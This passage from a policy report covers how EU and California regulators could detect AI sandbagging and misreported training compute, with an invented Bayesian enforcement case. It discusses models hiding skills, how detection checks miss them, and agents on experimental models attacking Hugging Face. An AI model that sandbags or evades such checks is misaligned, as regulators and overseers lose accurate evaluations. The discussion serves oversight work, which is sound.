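That result is little help to anyone trying to prove sandbagging, but it is fairly useful to a regulator deciding whether to designate a model. The regulator mainly needs to know what the model can do, and why it first scored low matters less. If one example is enough to bring out a dangerous skill in an open-weight model, any user could bring it out too.

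Training on the example worked only when it came from the same kind of task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities they deliberately hid may be easier to recover than ones a model hides without being made to. For a closed model, the regulator would need the developer to provide the parameters or a way to train the model.

### Scores that don't fit together

A model that hides one skill may show an odd pattern of results, such as solving hard problems in a field while failing easy ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patterns with the method CAISI uses to combine its tests. It applies the method to answers from up to 192 models on eight sets of safety questions, and flags models with an improbable mix of passes and failures.

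To try out the method, researchers told models to be unusually cautious, either throughout a test or only on some questions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the method caught at least 90% of the runs in which models were cautious selectively, but only 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. Comparing each model with its own earlier results closed most of this gap, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97%.

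Even so, most alarms would be false if sandbagging were rare. If five models in 100 sandbagged selectively, the pattern check would flag about 14, and nine or ten of those would be honest. The experiment also differs from the problem a regulator faces, because the models were following an instruction and were acting safer than usual, not less capable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't claim that their checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

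In theory, multiple-choice questions offer a neater check. A model that knows nothing should guess about 50 of 200 four-option questions correctly, and it will rarely get fewer than 38. If it gets only 20, it must know enough to avoid the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed this idea from the tests psychologists use to detect people faking an impairment. But when researchers told small models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations they tried produced a score significantly below chance.

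The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up by shuffling the options, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. A score far below chance would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score near chance doesn't rule it out.

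### Innocent causes, and the records that would show them

Nearly all these signals can have an ordinary explanation. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. To an outside tester, that could have looked much like a provider secretly using a cheaper model for some requests. When Mei and colleagues left one common group of settings out of their honest examples, their method wrongly flagged a model developer's own service in 27% of audits.

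| What a tester sees | Possible innocent cause | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in answers | An update, or a fault in the provider's machines | Dated list of versions and incidents |
| Small differences from the published model | Compression, which stores each parameter with fewer bits | Number format and software used on each date |
| A shift in the style or length of all answers | Different settings or added instructions | Saved settings and instructions |
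| The public model refuses questions that the tested one answered | Filters switched off for the test | Written agreement on the tested set-up |
| One skill far behind related ones | Little training data for it, or an attempt to remove a dangerous skill | Data records; test results before and after the removal |

The last cause in the table can produce real sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill may only hide it, so a developer acting in good faith could still end up with a model that scores below its ability.

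A developer could clear itself most convincingly if it had given the regulator a record of the model when submitting it for testing, before anyone became suspicious. The record could include the settings, added instructions, number format and a hash of the parameters. If the public model later seemed different, the regulator could ask the developer for its stored copy, check it against the hash, and run it with the recorded settings to see whether its answers matched the public ones.

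The developer would have to keep old versions for this, and log the date of each update and the compute it used. The hash would show that nobody had altered the stored copy, but not that customers' answers came from it. The regulator would still have to compare the stored copy's answers with answers bought anonymously at the time.

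## Acting on a suspicion

The checks described so far will rarely give a regulator proof. More often, the regulator will have a declared figure that looks too low and several pieces of evidence, each with a possible innocent explanation. It then has to decide how far to go, from questioning the developer privately to fining it or taking the model off the market.

### From a question to a fine

In the EU, one body would handle the whole case. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities take on other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 to articles of the AI Act. In a dispute over training compute, the steps would probably go like this:

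| Step | What happens | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | The AI Office asks how the developer calculated its figure | None needed |
| Formal request | It demands documents, such as job logs and a breakdown by training stage | 91 |
| Access to the model | Its evaluators test the model | 92 |
| Hearing | The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer replies | 101 |
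| Finding | The Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, or finds that the developer broke the Act | 52, 101 |
| Remedy | It requires corrective measures, has the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, or imposes a fine | 93, 101 |

The formal request is probably the most useful of these powers in a compute case. Wilson Sonsini warns developers that giving inaccurate information or ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine. Proving that a developer left a job out of its logs may be much easier than proving that a model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

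Access to the model helps less, because testing a model doesn't measure the compute used to train it. The listed powers don't clearly include entering a data centre, so an inspection may mean examining job logs and checkpoints that the developer hands over.

Designation suits a developer that failed to notify the Commission because of an honest mistake, since it requires no proof that the developer lied. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

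### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission describes informal talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, as "a first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers when the talks aren't sufficient. This is a sensible way to deal with honest errors, such as a developer using the narrower of the Commission's two compute counts. But a friendly question gives a dishonest developer time to alter its records. The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking at the start for hashes of the job logs and checkpoints.

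The first formal requests went out three weeks after the powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, found them less simple than the title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

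The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their models' hacking of outside organisations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This shows that the office will move from voluntary disclosure to formal demands within weeks. As of early December, it doesn't seem to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model, and none of these reports mentions a dispute over training compute.

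Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents at all. OpenAI's incident involved experimental models during testing. A developer that trained a very large model and never released it would probably also argue that the Act didn't apply.

### California and the Midas Project's complaints

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Neither allegation concerns training compute, but they show what can happen when an outsider makes a complaint.

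In February 2026 the Midas Project objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was "confident in our compliance".

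The September allegation is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said its older framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the new one explained how its practices met legal requirements.

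This second complaint looks stronger, because anyone can compare the framework with the reports. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI's reply doesn't fully explain the omission. OpenAI might still have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, and only an official with access to its documents could find out.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 since then. It may have rejected the complaints, still be working on them, or never have looked at them. An outsider who complained about training compute would have an even harder time, because they would have only a rough estimate to compare with the developer's figure.

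California did act against OpenAI over a different matter. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, the online library of AI models. State officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general still opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state sued on 16 November.

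The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

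If the state's account is right, an investigator may not get the records even with a subpoena. A regulator checking compute should therefore request specific records, such as the job logs for a particular cluster between two dates, so that any gap in the answer is obvious.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Northlake released a model in Europe this year and documented its training compute as 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. (The company and its numbers are invented.) The AI Office starts with a 10% suspicion that the true figure is above 10^25. It then obtains three pieces of evidence:

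- An outside estimate is high, which is three times likelier if the model exceeded the threshold than if it didn't.
- Chip records show that Northlake had more hardware than it needed for the declared run, which is twice as likely if the model exceeded the threshold.
- Cloud records show large jobs that the declaration doesn't explain, which is five times likelier.

The usual way to combine these is Bayes' rule, which works with odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

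(1 / 9) × 3 × 2 × 5 ≈ 3.3

Odds of 3.3 to 1 are a probability of about 77%. But multiplying all three numbers assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If the outside estimate and the cloud calculation both relied on the same mistaken guess about utilisation, both would be too high. The table assumes that when sources share an error completely, only the strongest source counts.

| Sources that share an error | Combined multiplier | Probability that the model exceeded 10^25 |
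|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 77% |
| Chip records and one other source | 15 | 63% |
| Outside estimate and cloud records | 10 | 53% |
| All three | 5 | 36% |

The starting suspicion matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 10%, the same three independent sources would raise it to only 38%. Random audits of other developers that report figures just below the threshold would help the AI Office estimate it better. The multipliers are also judgements, since nobody has measured how often such records mislead. The AI Office must also count evidence in Northlake's favour. For example, electricity readings that were half as likely if the model exceeded the threshold as if it didn't would lower 77% to 63%.

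How much probability is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Let k be the harm of acting against an innocent developer, divided by the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. Acting makes sense if the probability is above:

k / (1 + k)

If an unnecessary inspection does a quarter as much harm as a missed breach, the AI Office should inspect when the probability of a breach is above 20%. Every row of the table is above that threshold, so inspecting Northlake is justified even if all three sources share an error. The original 10% suspicion was below it and justified only asking a question. If a wrongful fine is ten times as harmful as a missed breach, the AI Office would need a probability of 91% to impose one, and no row is close to that.

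Proof that the model exceeded the threshold is not enough to justify a fine, because Northlake's figure is so close to the threshold that the Commission's 30% margin would excuse an honest estimate. If half of all such cases were honest mistakes, the probability that Northlake deserved a fine would be about 38%, not 77%.

At 40% utilisation, the declared training would have taken about 6 million H100-hours, so an inspector would look for roughly another 1.05 million, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the job logs show 1.2 million hours of fine-tuning that Northlake left out, the total rises to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office no longer has to rely on a probability estimate. It can ask Northlake to notify the Commission, or the Commission can designate the model without a notification. If an internal budget shows that Northlake knew the fine-tuning counted, there is also a good case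 for a fine.

### Would the penalties deter anyone?

A developer that cared only about money would compare the cost of complying with the penalty it expected to pay:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a fine once detected × size of the fine

Suppose Northlake has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €60 million, and complying would cost it €6 million. If the chance of detection is 30% and half of detected cases lead to a fine, the expected penalty is €9 million at the maximum, and complying is cheaper. If the Commission usually imposed a quarter of the maximum, the expected penalty would be €2.25 million, and Northlake would save money by cheating. The Commission has no record of fines under these rules that a developer could use to estimate the likely fine.

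California's penalty is much weaker. If each of the three releases that the Midas Project complained about in September counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, about 2% of the roughly $140 million that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs at the prices used earlier. A fine that small would have little effect on a developer that treated penalties as a business expense.

Losing the European market would cost a developer far more than a fine. If Northlake makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, six months without them would cost €200 million, more than three times its maximum fine. But the threat deters developers only if they believe it. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Failing to notify the Commission of an otherwise safe model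 probably wouldn't count as an extreme case.

Reputational damage is harder to estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after the February allegation, so bad publicity didn't visibly slow it down. An official finding that a company gave a regulator false figures might do more damage, especially if the company sells to banks or governments.

Personal liability could fill part of the gap. The European fine and SB 53's penalty both fall on the company, so the manager who chooses a low compute figure risks little. American securities law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and makes it a crime to knowingly certify false ones. Lawmakers could require the same for training compute. This would not guarantee honest reporting, since chip smuggling continues even though smugglers risk prison. But smugglers can make a great deal of money, and an executive would usually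 gain much less by signing a false compute figure.

### Secrecy and mistaken accusations

If 100 developers looked exactly like Northlake, about 23 of them would be below the threshold, even with independent evidence. Publicly naming all 100 would harm those 23, so it is fairer to ask questions privately at this stage. For the same reason, California's practice of neither confirming nor denying an investigation has some merit, although it frustrates complainants. The inquiries may not stay private, however. Virkkunen didn't name the companies when the first European requests went out in August, but the press had named two of them by October.

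The developer also has secrets to protect, since job logs could show competitors how it trains its models. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a developer may still prefer to redact as much as it can. The two sides could agree in advance that the developer may redact customers' names and the contents of its training data, but not chip-hours, dates or token counts. Inspectors could also read the full logs on the developer's premises and take away only totals and hashes.

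The regulator has to protect its own sources too. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and separate channels for complaints from the public and for companies that build on someone else's model. If a technician reports a hidden job and the AI Office immediately asks for that job's log, the developer may guess who reported it. Asking for every log from the same quarter would hide the source better, but the regulator would have more to read. The developer is entitled to answer the case against it before being fined, so a tip the regulator can't disclose is more useful for finding documents than as evidence.

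### Staff, and developers out of reach

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a full compute audit took four people three months, the whole unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. That is fewer than the 55 to 85 models that may now be above the European threshold, and there are also models declared just below it to check. The unit's main job is evaluating models, which is different work from auditing a cluster's accounts. The AI Office will have to choose its cases, and it would help to pick a few at random so that developers with tidy paperwork can't assume they won't be audited.

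California may face a similar shortage. Its complaint in a single case, against OpenAI, lists eight lawyers under the attorney general's name. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

The AI Office can send a request to a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou that supplies the European market, but it may not get an answer. A company with European customers has a reason to reply because it could lose sales. A developer that publishes an open-weight model and earns nothing in Europe can ignore the request, and a fine would be hard to collect. Withdrawing the model wouldn't achieve much either, because people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

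The AI Office could still designate such a model from public evidence. It could also ask the European companies that build products on the model what the developer told them about its training. These companies do have something to lose, but they may know no more than the AI Office does.
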